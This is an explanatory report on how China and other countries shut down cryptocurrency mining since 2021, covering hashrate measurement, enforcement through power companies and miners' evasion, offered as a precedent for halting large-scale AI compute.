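# National cryptocurrency mining crackdowns as precedents for shutting down large-scale compute

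## How mining works and how its scale is measured

Cryptocurrency mining is the use of computers to keep the shared ledger of a digital currency in return for newly issued coins. Bitcoin, which started in January 2009, is the oldest and largest such currency. Its miners fill warehouses with specialised machines, and *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) cites estimates that they use as much electricity as the Netherlands. Since 2021 China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kosovo, Russia, Malaysia and Venezuela have each tried to shut down some or all of the mining on their territory, while New York, Québec and other places have refused new mines permits or power. Mining is the one form of large-scale computing that states have repeatedly tried to shut down, so their experience bears on whether a government could order the training of advanced AI models to stop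 and enforce the order.

### Proof of work

No central authority keeps Bitcoin's ledger. Miners group transactions into blocks, and roughly every ten minutes one miner wins the right to add the next block to the chain through a contest called proof of work. Each miner assembles a block header, which contains a summary of the transactions, a timestamp, a reference to the previous block and a number called a nonce. The miner's machine then runs the header through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number nobody can predict in advance. If the result falls below a threshold, the block is valid and the miner broadcasts it. Otherwise, the machine changes the nonce and tries again. Nobody knows a better method than blind guessing, and a failed guess doesn't improve the odds of the next one. Checking a winning guess takes only one calculation.

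The winner collects 3.125 new bitcoins plus the fees that users attach to their transactions. In November 2026, fees made up less than 1% of the winner's total. Hashrate is the number of guesses that mining machines make per second. It is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second. In late November 2026, the whole network ran at a little over 1,000 EH/s.

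Early miners used the processors in ordinary personal computers. They moved on to GPUs, general-purpose parallel processors also used for graphics and AI, and then to ASICs, chips built for a single task. A Bitcoin ASIC computes Bitcoin's hash function and has no other practical use. Some other currencies were designed to suit GPUs. The most important was Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, which abandoned proof of work in September 2022. The type of chip matters for any shutdown because the owner of an idle GPU can use it for other work, while the owner of an idle Bitcoin ASIC can only sell it, scrap it or mine elsewhere.

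A miner working alone with one modern ASIC, which makes about 230 trillion guesses per second, would find a block about once in 85 years on a network of 1,038 EH/s. Miners therefore join pools, services that combine their hashrate and share out the rewards. The pool's server sends each miner a block to work on, and the miner sends back near misses, guesses that meet an easier threshold than the real one. The server counts these to measure each miner's work and pays accordingly. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), the four largest pools coordinated more than 75% of Bitcoin's hashrate in the second half of 2024. The machines belong to many owners in many countries, but most of them connect to the servers of a few pools.

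### Cheap power, and why governments object

Electricity makes up more than 80% of a mining firm's cash operating costs, according to the same Cambridge survey, and the median firm paid $45 per megawatt-hour. Every miner sells an identical product at the same world price, so a miner's survival depends largely on the cost of its power. A mine needs few staff and little beyond a power supply and an internet connection, so its owner can locate it where electricity is cheapest. Before China's ban of 2021, George and colleagues report, nearly 90% of Chinese Bitcoin mining was in four energy-rich western provinces. Some operators moved with the seasons. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, traced machines moving from Xinjiang, where coal supplied most of the power, to Sichuan for the rainy season and its cheap hydropower. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining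 rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 wet season.

Miners' search for cheap electricity also explains most government opposition to mining. Where a state sells electricity below cost, miners use the subsidy to produce coins for themselves. Where supply is tight, new mines running day and night can cause shortages. Kazakhstan had repeated outages in late 2021, after many miners had moved there. Mining also raises local electricity prices, so other customers may pay more. Governments object to carbon emissions too, which George and colleagues give as China's reason for its ban. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) adds a monetary motive, the fear that cryptocurrency would weaken the national currency. Russia's central bank likewise lobbied to outlaw mining. A government's motive affects what it counts as success. If mines move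 to a neighboring country, that may satisfy a government trying to relieve its grid, but not one trying to lower global emissions.

### From hashrate to gigawatts

Grid operators think in gigawatts and the mining industry in exahashes. The conversion is a multiplication:

power = hashrate × energy per hash

The Cambridge researchers estimated that the average Bitcoin machine in service in June 2024 used 28.2 joules per trillion guesses. One EH/s is a million trillion guesses per second, so each EH/s drew 28.2 million joules per second, or 28.2 megawatts. Their figures imply a network of about 557 EH/s at the time, which would have drawn 15.7 gigawatts. Running that load for a year uses about 138 terawatt-hours, which matches the annual consumption they report. Cutting off one gigawatt of average machines would have removed about 35 EH/s.

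Energy per hash is the least certain term in the formula. Anyone can estimate the network's hashrate from public data, but the mix of old and new machines is private, and the Cambridge figure comes from a survey of 49 firms with nearly half of the world's hashrate. That figure also goes out of date quickly. Average efficiency improved by 24% in the year to June 2024, so hashrate can climb while power use stays flat. A country whose miners run old machines will see a larger drop in electricity demand for each exahash it switches off.

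### How anyone knows the total

Nobody can read the world's hashrate off a meter, because miners do not have to announce themselves. It has to come from the blocks. Every block carries the current difficulty, a number that expresses how hard a valid block is to find. At difficulty D, each guess succeeds with a probability of one in D × 2³² (2³² is about 4.3 billion). A block therefore takes D × 2³² guesses on average, and dividing by the average time between blocks gives the guesses per second. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Entropy-Based Evidence for Bitcoin's Discrete Time Mechanism*, derive the standard estimator in this way:

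hashrate = difficulty × 2³² / average block interval

In the second half of November 2026, for example, difficulty was 134.82 trillion, and BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives an average block interval of 9 minutes 18 seconds, or 558 seconds. Multiplying 134.82 trillion by 2³² and dividing by 558 yields 1.038 × 10²¹ guesses per second, or 1,038 EH/s.

The estimate is more precise when it is based on more blocks, because blocks are found at random. The number found in a given period closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events and has a variance equal to its mean. At the intended pace, miners find 144 blocks a day, with a standard deviation of 12 (the square root of 144), or about 8%. Comparing one day with the next raises the error to nearly 12%, so an apparent overnight fall of 10% may be due to chance alone.

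| Averaging window | Expected blocks | Random error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 144 | 8.3% |
| 3 days | 432 | 4.8% |
| 7 days | 1,008 | 3.1% |
| 14 days | 2,016 | 2.2% |
| 30 days | 4,320 | 1.5% |

Hashrate estimates from very short windows can be far too high or too low. *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, by the engineer Jameson Lopp, compares estimates made when the true figure was around 350 EH/s. The last single block implied 4,470 EH/s because it arrived within seconds of the one before, while the last 1,000 blocks implied 342 EH/s. Long gaps between blocks have the opposite effect. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026) reported that the network went 98 minutes without a block on 26 November 2026, the longest gap since July. This doesn't imply that any machines stopped, because with a ten-minute average, chance alone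 should produce a gap that long about once every four months.

Bowden, Keeler and colleagues (2018), in *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain*, tested Bitcoin's history against the textbook model, a Poisson process with a constant rate. They firmly rejected it, mainly because hashrate keeps changing while difficulty adjusts only in steps. They also found thousands of blocks with false timestamps. Neither problem much affects an average over hundreds of blocks. But because hashrate changes, the length of the averaging window matters, since a long window smooths out real events as well as luck. The industry has settled on seven days. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, has proposed publishing a 95% confidence band instead of a single line. Pools provide a second estimate because they count their members' work directly. In Lopp's comparison, their combined figure of 362 EH/s was close to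 the estimate from the blocks, but outsiders cannot check the figures that pools publish.

How clearly a crackdown shows up in block data therefore depends on how much hashrate it removes. If half of the world's miners stopped at once, slower block production would reveal it within a day or two. But if a country with 3% of global hashrate switched off every machine, the seven-day average of estimated hashrate would move by no more than its ordinary random error.

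### What happens when some miners stop

Bitcoin's software corrects for changes in hashrate. Every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, it compares the time those blocks took with the intended 14 days and rescales the difficulty by the ratio:

new difficulty = old difficulty × 14 days / actual time

The 2,016 blocks that ended on 27 November 2026 took 13.0 days, so difficulty rose by 7.61%, to 145.09 trillion. The previous set had taken 15.4 days, and difficulty had fallen by 9.13%.

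Suppose that a ban shuts down half of the world's machines just after a reset. Blocks now arrive every 20 minutes. Each remaining miner earns what it earned before, because its chance per guess has not changed. The next reset comes after 28 days instead of the usual 14, because its timing depends on the number of blocks mined. Difficulty then halves, blocks again arrive every ten minutes, and every remaining machine earns twice as many coins. Once difficulty has adjusted, the network pays out about 450 new bitcoins a day however many machines are running, and a miner's expected income is its share of the total hashrate times that amount. Ibañez and colleagues call mining a zero-sum game for this reason.

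So an effective ban increases the rewards for every miner it fails to reach. Miners abroad can buy the idle machines, and those at home have more reason to mine in secret. Ibañez and colleagues conclude that total hashrate should eventually return to its old level, provided that the ban does not affect Bitcoin's price. A fall in price can outweigh the increase in bitcoin earned. After the difficulty reset of 14 November 2026, each machine earned about 10% more bitcoin, but the price had dropped from $81,287 to $64,115 over the preceding two weeks, which left miners worse off in dollars. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) cautioned that lower difficulty does not guarantee a profit.

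Low bitcoin prices can also shrink the network without any government action. In late November 2026, hashrate was about 8% lower than a year earlier, and the analytics firm Glassnode, cited by 品傳媒, attributed the drop to bitcoin's low price. A fall in global hashrate does not by itself show which miners switched off, where or why.

### Which country the machines are in

Nearly everyone relies on the same source for the location of mining, a map by country from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge. Its data begin in September 2019 and come from mining pools. Miners' machines connect to a pool's server over the internet, and the pool can usually tell which country they are in from their IP addresses. Partner pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and, later, Foundry) added up their members' hashrate by country and sent Cambridge the totals, without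 the addresses. The researchers merged the totals and scaled them up to the whole network.

The partner pools held between 32% and 38% of global hashrate, depending on the period. The map's accuracy therefore depends on their customers resembling those of other pools, although most of the sample came from pools with Chinese roots. It also depends on internet addresses showing where machines are, but miners can hide their location with a virtual private network or another proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from elsewhere. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) lists Germany at 3.06% of world hashrate and Ireland at 1.97%, though the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

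They argue that the distortion is moderate in normal times because routing through a distant server delays a miner's messages, which costs the miner money when a rival's block arrives first. They make an exception for sudden shocks such as a government ban, which give miners a strong reason to hide. The method is therefore least reliable for judging the effect of a crackdown.

A country's percentage share on the map can mislead even when the locations are right. Between August 2021 and January 2022, Canada's hashrate rose from 11.54 to 12.15 EH/s, but its share fell from 9.55% to 6.48% because hashrate in the rest of the world grew faster.

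The monthly series was also short-lived. The newest country figures on the map were from January 2022 when Ibañez and colleagues needed them in 2024, so they filled the gap partly by assumption, halving Kazakhstan's share to account for its crackdown. The 2025 Cambridge survey asked firms where they mined and placed 75.4% of the reported hashrate in the United States. Firms that mine in breach of a ban have little reason to respond to such a survey. Its researchers also warn that most respondents were American and that countries such as Russia are probably undercounted.

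## How China's order reached the power switch

China's 2021 shutdown began on 21 May, when a committee of the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for action against Bitcoin mining in half a sentence about financial risk. The central government left regional governments to act on it, and over the next four weeks several regions ordered mines to close. In Sichuan the order went directly to the electricity companies, which cut the mines' power two days later. Detailed national rules did not come until September.

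### One clause from Beijing

The Financial Stability and Development Committee, which coordinated China's financial regulators, made the May statement at a meeting chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, a member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau. The official summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), is mostly about monetary policy, the health of smaller banks and the exchange rate. It mentions mining once, in a list of ways to control financial risk, where participants called on the authorities to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". It contains no deadline, penalty or instruction to any particular agency. Two days later, The Block's *China's bitcoin crackdown comment sparks USDT sell-off on OTC desks* (2021) described local traders and miners as alarmed, but nobody could yet tell whether or how the government would follow up.

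The clause mattered more in some regions than in others. Inner Mongolia had already decided to close its mines. On 9 March its planning, industry and energy authorities issued a notice on the region's energy targets for 2021–25, and China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021) gives April as the deadline for existing mines to shut. Sichuan, by contrast, had courted miners. Ye and Feng, in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*, say its order of 18 June reversed a lenient policy. The agencies that signed the order cited meetings of the committee and the provincial government among their grounds. Inner Mongolia would probably have closed its mines without the May statement, though perhaps more slowly. Sichuan seems unlikely to have done so without pressure from Beijing, since the rainy season was just starting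 and the province had hydropower to spare.

### The regional orders

The main documents of 2021 differed in scope, and not all of them reached the public through official channels.

| Date (2021) | Issuing body | Main content | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Inner Mongolia's planning, industry and energy authorities | Close existing mines by April, approve no new ones | Government notice, covered in the state press |
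| 21 May | State Council financial committee | "Combat" mining and trading | Government website |
| 25 May | Inner Mongolia's planning commission | Eight draft measures | Official draft, open for comment until 1 June |
| 9 June | Qinghai's industry department | Close all mines | Government document, in the press the same day |
| 12 June | Yunnan's energy administration | Clean up mines' power use by the end of June | Agency confirmation |
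| 18 June | Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau | Close 26 named sites by 20 June, search for others | Leak on social media |
| 3 September | National planning commission and ten other central bodies | Ban new mines, phase out existing ones | Planning commission's website, 24 September |

Inner Mongolia's draft of 25 May was the first attempt to spell out what the committee's clause would mean in practice. It came from the regional branch of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia set to impose eight measures on crypto mining ban* translates the measures in full. Most of them target the businesses that miners depend on. Industrial parks, data centres and power stations that hosted or supplied mines would face closer supervision, and sanctions if they hid a mine or closed it too slowly. Among companies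 involved in mining, data-centre and cloud firms would lose their policy benefits, and telecoms and internet companies would lose their licences. Internet cafés that mined would have to suspend business. Anyone who supplied a mine with power privately and without approval would face criminal proceedings.

Two more measures dealt with money laundering and illegal fundraising. The final measure would put mining companies and their staff on a national list of dishonest persons, which can bar people from bank services and from buying plane or train tickets. It would also refer officials who protected miners to the Communist Party's discipline inspectors.

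Miners had some reason to doubt these threats. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Inner Mongolia's previous crackdown, in September 2019, had concentrated on data centres and given mining firms time to wind down. Bobby Lee, founder of one of China's earliest cryptocurrency exchanges, told a conference that the key question was whether local authorities would enforce the new plan. The region had at least begun to look for violators, and had just opened a platform where the public could report mines, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021).

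The June orders varied in scope. Qinghai's covered every mine in the province. *China's Qinghai Province Has Ordered All Crypto Miners to Shut Down* (2021) reports that a notice issued shortly before in Xinjiang, the largest mining region, applied only to some miners. Yunnan's energy administration focused on electricity use and set a deadline of the end of the month. Fortune's *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining* (2021) qualifies the word "bans" with "sort of" in its headline.

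### Inside the Sichuan notice

The Sichuan notice gives the most detailed view of how an order travelled from an office to a switch. The province's planning commission and energy bureau issued it on Friday 18 June. They addressed it to city governments and to the state-owned companies that generated and delivered the province's electricity. CoinDesk published a full English translation, which divides the work as follows:

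- The Sichuan branch of State Grid, the national grid company, had already inspected 26 customers and reported them as potential mines. Local governments had to screen these sites and shut them down by Sunday 20 June, with the help of State Grid and Sichuan Energy Investment Group.
- The planning commission would monitor electricity use and the progress of the shutdown, and report daily.
- State-owned power companies had to investigate all their other customers, cut off any mine at once and report the results by 25 June.
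- Local governments had to search their own territory, close any mine they found and report by the same date. They could approve no new mines.

The notice made local governments responsible for the result, but the power companies had physical control because they could stop a mine without entering it. Daily reports on electricity use let the planning commission check on both. A local official who left a mine running would have had to explain the electricity it used.

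The timetable left little room for mistakes or objections. *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (Huang, 2021) reports that the authorities had one weekend to check 26 suspected mines and close any they confirmed. The translated text contains no appeal procedure or offer of compensation. Miners in the city of Ya'an had slightly more warning, because they were told on Thursday night to switch off for inspection.

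Huang reports that the machines lost power in the early hours of Sunday. Working groups later came to make sure that mines had stopped and operators had removed their machines, a former miner told Agence France-Presse in a report carried by Hong Kong Free Press. Removal mattered because a power company can restore supply as quickly as it can cut it.

All of this rests on a leaked document. Forkast, a digital-asset news site, traced an early report to PANews, a Chinese cryptocurrency outlet that cited unnamed sources. CoinDesk, The Block and the *South China Morning Post* each said they had verified a copy. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reports that the energy bureau, one of the two agencies behind the notice, told reporters on the day of issue that it was still checking whether the documents were authentic, though industry sources assured Caixin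 that they were. By 24 June, when Huang's article appeared in the state-run *China Daily*, the notice was publicly acknowledged. Its main terms are therefore well established, but the detailed English wording is a news site's translation.

### Why the power companies could act so fast

The Chinese state owned the companies that controlled the mines' power supply. These companies lost paying customers when the mines closed, and the authorities knew this would happen. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining* reported that the Sichuan Energy Bureau had called the state power companies to a meeting earlier in June to ask how many mines they supplied and how a shutdown would affect the local hydropower economy. The companies had therefore already counted their mining customers when the order came.

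The government also knew where dozens of Sichuan's mines were, because they had registered with it. Sichuan had set up industrial parks to attract heavy users of electricity, so that its rainy-season hydropower would not go to waste, and from 2020 dozens of mines obtained approval to operate there. They applied, registered and paid a premium to the local government and State Grid in return for a stable supply. Most of the 26 sites on the Sichuan list had registered this way, and The Block suggests that this made them the first targets.

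Inner Mongolia had a similar list. In August 2020 its industry department sent the regional power company the names of 21 mines that should no longer receive discounted electricity, according to The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face* (2020). Officials in both places had compiled records to promote mining or to price its electricity, and the same kind of record could be used to shut mines down. Miners who had followed the rules were the easiest to find, so miners elsewhere who expect a ban have a reason not to register.

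Before 2021, state ownership and good records had not been enough to restrain mining. State-owned China Telecom operated one of the 21 mines on the Inner Mongolian list. Officials in remote areas welcomed miners for the revenue, and earlier efforts to restrain the industry had failed at the local level, according to Fortune's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021). The 2021 orders made it personally riskier for officials to tolerate mining. Inner Mongolia threatened them with party discipline. Sichuan's agencies told local governments to be more aware of their "political stance", which in Chinese official language refers to loyalty to the party leadership.

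Energy targets also favored closing mines. Inner Mongolia's March notice was part of a policy called dual control, which limits both a region's total energy use and its energy use per unit of economic output. Mines employed so few people that closing them was a relatively painless way to meet these limits. George and colleagues estimate that the ban reduced electricity consumption by about 5% in each of the four main mining provinces.

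Concerns about coal mine safety may have made the crackdown more urgent in the coal regions. A participant in high-level government meetings told Bloomberg (in an article republished by Fortune) that demand from cryptocurrency mining had encouraged coal producers to reopen idle pits without permission. One such pit, in Xinjiang, had flooded in April and trapped 21 people. The account comes from anonymous sources, and it explains little about the crackdown in Sichuan, where most crypto mines ran on hydropower.

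### Where the order was weak

State Grid could cut off only the customers it supplied. Many mines in Sichuan and Yunnan bought electricity directly from small private hydropower plants. Under this arrangement, known as direct supply, the power bypassed the grid company and the sales did not appear in its accounts. The industrial parks were partly meant to draw miners away from these deals. In its notice, Sichuan told the state power companies and local governments to widen their inspections, but The Block doubted how thoroughly state companies would search for mines that used electricity they did not supply.

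Local governments had to deal with these plants separately. In August, two months after the cutoff in Sichuan, the government of Yingjiang county, in Yunnan, ordered all hydropower stations to stop illegally supplying miners and threatened to force those that refused, according to U.Today's *China Bans Hydropower Stations from Supplying Cryptocurrency Mining Companies* (2021). An order to one grid company had reached 26 large sites in a weekend, but to stop direct supply, officials had to visit or threaten many small producers that were earning money from the miners.

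Sichuan's earlier leniency had also falsely reassured miners and given some of them more time. Caixin reported that many in the industry expected the province to spare them because hydropower did less harm to China's emission targets than coal. Local officials seem to have expected a gentler process too. On 17 June, authorities in Ya'an promised the province that they would eliminate Bitcoin and Ether mining within a year, but the provincial notice issued the next day gave the listed sites until Sunday. By then, mining companies had had four weeks to interpret the signals from Beijing, and at least one had already announced a move abroad.

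### National rules and electricity penalties

The regional orders set different deadlines and exemptions. The NDRC, the central bank and nine other central bodies replaced these with a common framework, the Notice on Rectifying Virtual Currency Mining Activities. The notice is dated 3 September, and the NDRC posted it on its website on 24 September.

On paper the notice was milder than Sichuan's order. It prohibited new mines but gave existing ones time to leave, and CoinDesk (2021) noted that it did not ban mining completely. Under the notice, the central government coordinates, each province bears overall responsibility for its territory, and cities and counties do the work, so CoinDesk goes too far in describing it as a transfer of full control from provincial and city governments to the centre. The agencies strengthened central control by changing how Beijing judges local officials. Xinhua's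 *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that a province's success in preventing new mines became part of the assessment of its energy-saving performance.

The notice requires power companies to check that new applications for supply do not come from mines. Generators may not sell to miners through the grid or dedicated lines, and the notice mentions small hydropower companies in particular, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). This closed, at least in law, the gap that direct supply had left in June. Mines also lost access to the power market, where large users can negotiate cheaper electricity.

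During the exit period, existing mines had to pay a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which provinces could raise. Inner Mongolia set it at 1 yuan and Sichuan at 2 yuan. The minimum surcharge was about $46 per megawatt-hour at the exchange rate of the time. The median firm in the Cambridge survey paid roughly that much in total for electricity, so even the minimum would have about doubled a typical miner's power bill.

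Some provinces later used electricity prices to punish miners who had secretly stayed in business. Forkast reported that the planning commission of Tianjin, a city on the northern coast, sent grid companies a list of miners who should pay an extra 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Guizhou, a province in the southwest, set a backdated rate of 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour for all the electricity a hidden mine had used, according to Forkast. A 10-megawatt mine running without a break uses 7.2 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days, so at Guizhou's rate its owner would owe 14.4 million yuan, or about $2 million, for every such month before discovery.

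The notice is an administrative document that ranks below a law, and it did not make mining a crime in itself. It drew much of its force from other rules. Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”* reported that the NDRC added mining to its catalogue of industries for elimination. Companies may not invest in listed industries, and banks must refuse those industries credit and try to recover existing loans. Courts also stopped enforcing mining contracts. In one case, a company sued the operator of a Beijing computing centre for 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income after repeated power failures. The judges declared the contract void and dismissed the claim, and the Supreme People's Court published the case as a model in February 2023.

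The agencies also anticipated that miners would pose as ordinary data centres. The notice forbids this and requires data-centre operators to promise in writing that they will not mine. Shanghai's version, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委 市发展改革委关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), required operators to inspect their own sites, stop any mining by their customers and return a stamped pledge by 25 June 2022. The city records on its public credit platform whether operators keep the promise, and it can charge violators higher electricity prices.

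These rules have outlasted the campaign that produced them. In February 2026, Chinese agencies issued a notice on virtual currencies that repealed a separate 2021 notice on trading. Liao, Xia and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, note that the 2026 notice keeps the closure of existing mines and the ban on new ones. CryptoSlate (2026) describes the notice as agency guidance rather than a statute, so China's prohibition still rests mainly on administrative orders.

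### Discipline for officials who protected miners

By the autumn of 2021, inspectors in the wealthy coastal provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangsu had found hundreds of miners using electricity at public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). Ouyang's *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021) reports that in November NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei announced a campaign against industrial-scale mining and mining by state entities. Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps* adds that the NDRC was giving provinces and cities more responsibility for investigations.

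That same month, the Communist Party expelled Xiao Yi, the former party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province. *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption* (Wang) calls this the first expulsion over alleged corruption linked to mining. The court that later convicted Xiao said he had given local mining firms public money and help with electricity between 2017 and 2021. One of them, Jiumu Group Genesis Technology, passed itself off as a big-data and cloud-computing business, according to *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023). State television reported that Xiao had told the firm to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect.

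The operation used about a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency site, reports that the mine had 160,000 machines and that prosecutors allege Xiao had departments falsify statistics and reclassify the electricity. If the allegations are correct, the official in charge kept a very large mine hidden in the city's power records. The method that worked in Sichuan, where State Grid listed suspects from among its own customers, depends on unaltered records.

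Xiao pleaded guilty in December 2022, and in August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison. The life term was for bribery, according to ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, although news coverage tied it to mining. He received six years for abuse of power, the charge that covered his support for miners. He had taken more than 125 million yuan in bribes since 2008, and Caixin's *Senior Provincial Official Pleads Guilty to Graft and Flouting Crypto Ban* (2022) connects his corruption to construction contracts and promotions. His punishment came too late to explain why officials obeyed in June 2021, when they faced only the threat of discipline. After November of that year, any local leader who still sheltered a mine had the example of a colleague who had lost his career partly for doing the same.

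## How fast capacity fell in China

Bitcoin's global hashrate fell by about 45% between early May and mid-July 2021. More than half of the loss came in the three weeks after 13 June, when China's regional orders took effect. Block data show closely when the fall happened but not which country's machines stopped, so electricity statistics from the Chinese provinces are a useful second check.

### China's share before the ban

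China had been losing its lead for more than a year before the State Council committee's statement of 21 May 2021. Rauchs found that China's share of world hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8%. In *Is China's Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining's emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*, Mellor (2021) presented the decline as an early result of the crackdown, but the figures end a month before the committee's statement.

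The 46% may also be too low. *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (The Block, 2021) notes that Foundry, a pool with mainly American customers, joined the Cambridge sample only in February 2021. The decline was real, because data from the three original pools already showed China at 65% in April 2020. *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) quotes Cambridge figures of 70.9 EH/s for China, or 44% of the world total, in May 2021, the last month before most of the closures.

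### From the statement to the trough

- 13 May: Difficulty rose to 25.05 trillion, the high point given in The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021). With blocks every ten minutes, this corresponds to 179 EH/s.
- 21 May: The State Council committee called for action against mining.
- 25 May: The seven-day average of hashrate had dropped by about 21% in ten days, according to Maddrey (2021), in *State of the Network*.
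- 9 June: Xinjiang ordered mines in the Zhundong industrial zone to close. Mines drawing 1.9 gigawatts reportedly shut down, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown* (2021).
- 13 June: The seven-day average stood at 136 EH/s, a figure from Copeland, in *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%*.
- 18 June: Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off 26 sites within two days. The seven-day average was 127 EH/s.
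- 19 June: The one-day average was 111 EH/s. Three of the five largest pools had lost between 10% and 22% of their hashrate since the order.
- 27 June: Hashrate reached its lowest daily value, 57.47 EH/s, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.
- 3 July: Bitcoin's software reduced difficulty by 27.94%, the largest cut in its history.
- 17–18 July: A fourth consecutive cut, of 4.81%, took difficulty to 13.67 trillion. Hashrate had been stable for about two weeks.

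Capacity fell in two steps, and the ban does not clearly explain the first. A ten-day decline reported on 25 May must have started around 15 May, six days before the statement. Falling prices probably didn't force many machines off. Bitcoin was crashing after Elon Musk announced on 12 May that Tesla would stop accepting it, but Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, describes 2021 as a year of soaring mining profits. Some miners may have been moving machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, as they did every year.

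If hashrate was about 180 EH/s before the May decline, it was about 142 EH/s afterward, and it changed little from then until 13 June. It then fell 38% in under three weeks, to 85 EH/s. The committee's statement alone had much less visible effect than the regional orders that followed.

The pools' losses also suggest that the lost capacity was in China. CoinDesk reported that 1THash, a pool run by a Sichuan mining company, had lost about 70% of its hashrate in one week of mid-June. It then lost another 46% within a day of the Sichuan order. The network's estimated hashrate fell from 127 to 111 EH/s that day, but this would be weak evidence by itself because a one-day estimate has a random error of about 8%.

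### How deep the trough was

The figure of 57.47 EH/s exaggerates the lasting loss because it covers a single day. Difficulty was then 19.93 trillion, which the standard formula converts to about 57.5 EH/s for a day with 58 blocks. Glassnode's *The Week On-chain (Week 27, 2021)* (2021) reports 58 blocks on the slowest day, instead of the intended 144, but dates that day to 28 June. K33's *23 minute blocks* dates it to Sunday the 27th, as Cambridge does.

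A network running steadily at 85 EH/s would have found about 86 blocks a day at that difficulty, with a standard deviation of about nine. A day with 58 blocks is three standard deviations below that. Hashrate probably did fall below 85 EH/s, but the low count on the worst day of the month also reflects some bad luck.

Difficulty is a steadier guide because each new value reflects 2,016 blocks. Blocks had averaged 13.9 minutes before the record cut, against a target of 10, and 10 divided by 13.9 is 0.72, which matches the 28% reduction. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Difficulty Adjustment Experiences 28% Drop, Largest Ever As Miners Exit China* gives the new value as 14.36 trillion, and CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Records Largest Drop in History, Price Jumps* gives the time of the change as 06:25 UTC. From the May peak to mid-July, difficulty fell by 45%, equivalent to a fall in hashrate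 from 179 to 98 EH/s. This is within Glassnode's estimate of a sustained loss of 38% to 49%.

The share of China's mining that stopped is harder to establish. In *Geographic shift*, Rauchs (2021) reports that global hashrate fell 38% in June, notes that this was roughly China's earlier share, and infers that Chinese miners stopped at the same time. This seems to fit the mining pools' location data, which, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, showed China's share at zero in July and August.

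But a 38% fall fits other combinations equally well. For example, the network would have lost the same amount if China had held 55% of the world's hashrate and 70% of its miners had stopped. The figure of zero is also doubtful, since the Cambridge researchers themselves think that many Chinese miners kept mining behind foreign proxy servers.

### The evidence from electricity use

A machine behind a proxy server still draws power. George and colleagues therefore looked for the ban in provincial electricity consumption, using monthly figures for 31 provinces from January 2018 to July 2023. They compared the four main mining provinces (Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and Yunnan) with the other 27 in a difference-in-differences design. This method takes the change in the mining provinces after the ban and subtracts the change in the others over the same period. Their regression is:

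Y(i,t) = β × Mining(i) × Post(t) + Γ × X(i,t) + α(i,m) + α(t) + ε(i,t)

- Y(i,t) is the electricity that province i used in month t.
- Mining(i) equals 1 for the four mining provinces and 0 for the rest. Post(t) equals 1 from May 2021 onwards.
- X(i,t) contains temperature, rain, humidity and wind, and Γ their effects. The model also gives each province its own straight-line trend.
- α(i,m) is a separate baseline for each province in each calendar month m, which absorbs winter heating and the rainy season. α(t) absorbs anything that affected every province in the same month, such as a national slowdown.
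- ε(i,t) is whatever remains unexplained.

β is the extra change in a mining province after the ban. It measures the ban's effect only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban. They did so in the year before it, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

George and colleagues estimate that each mining province used 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month less than it otherwise would have, about 5% of its earlier consumption. The reduction across all four provinces comes to 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59% of China's total consumption.

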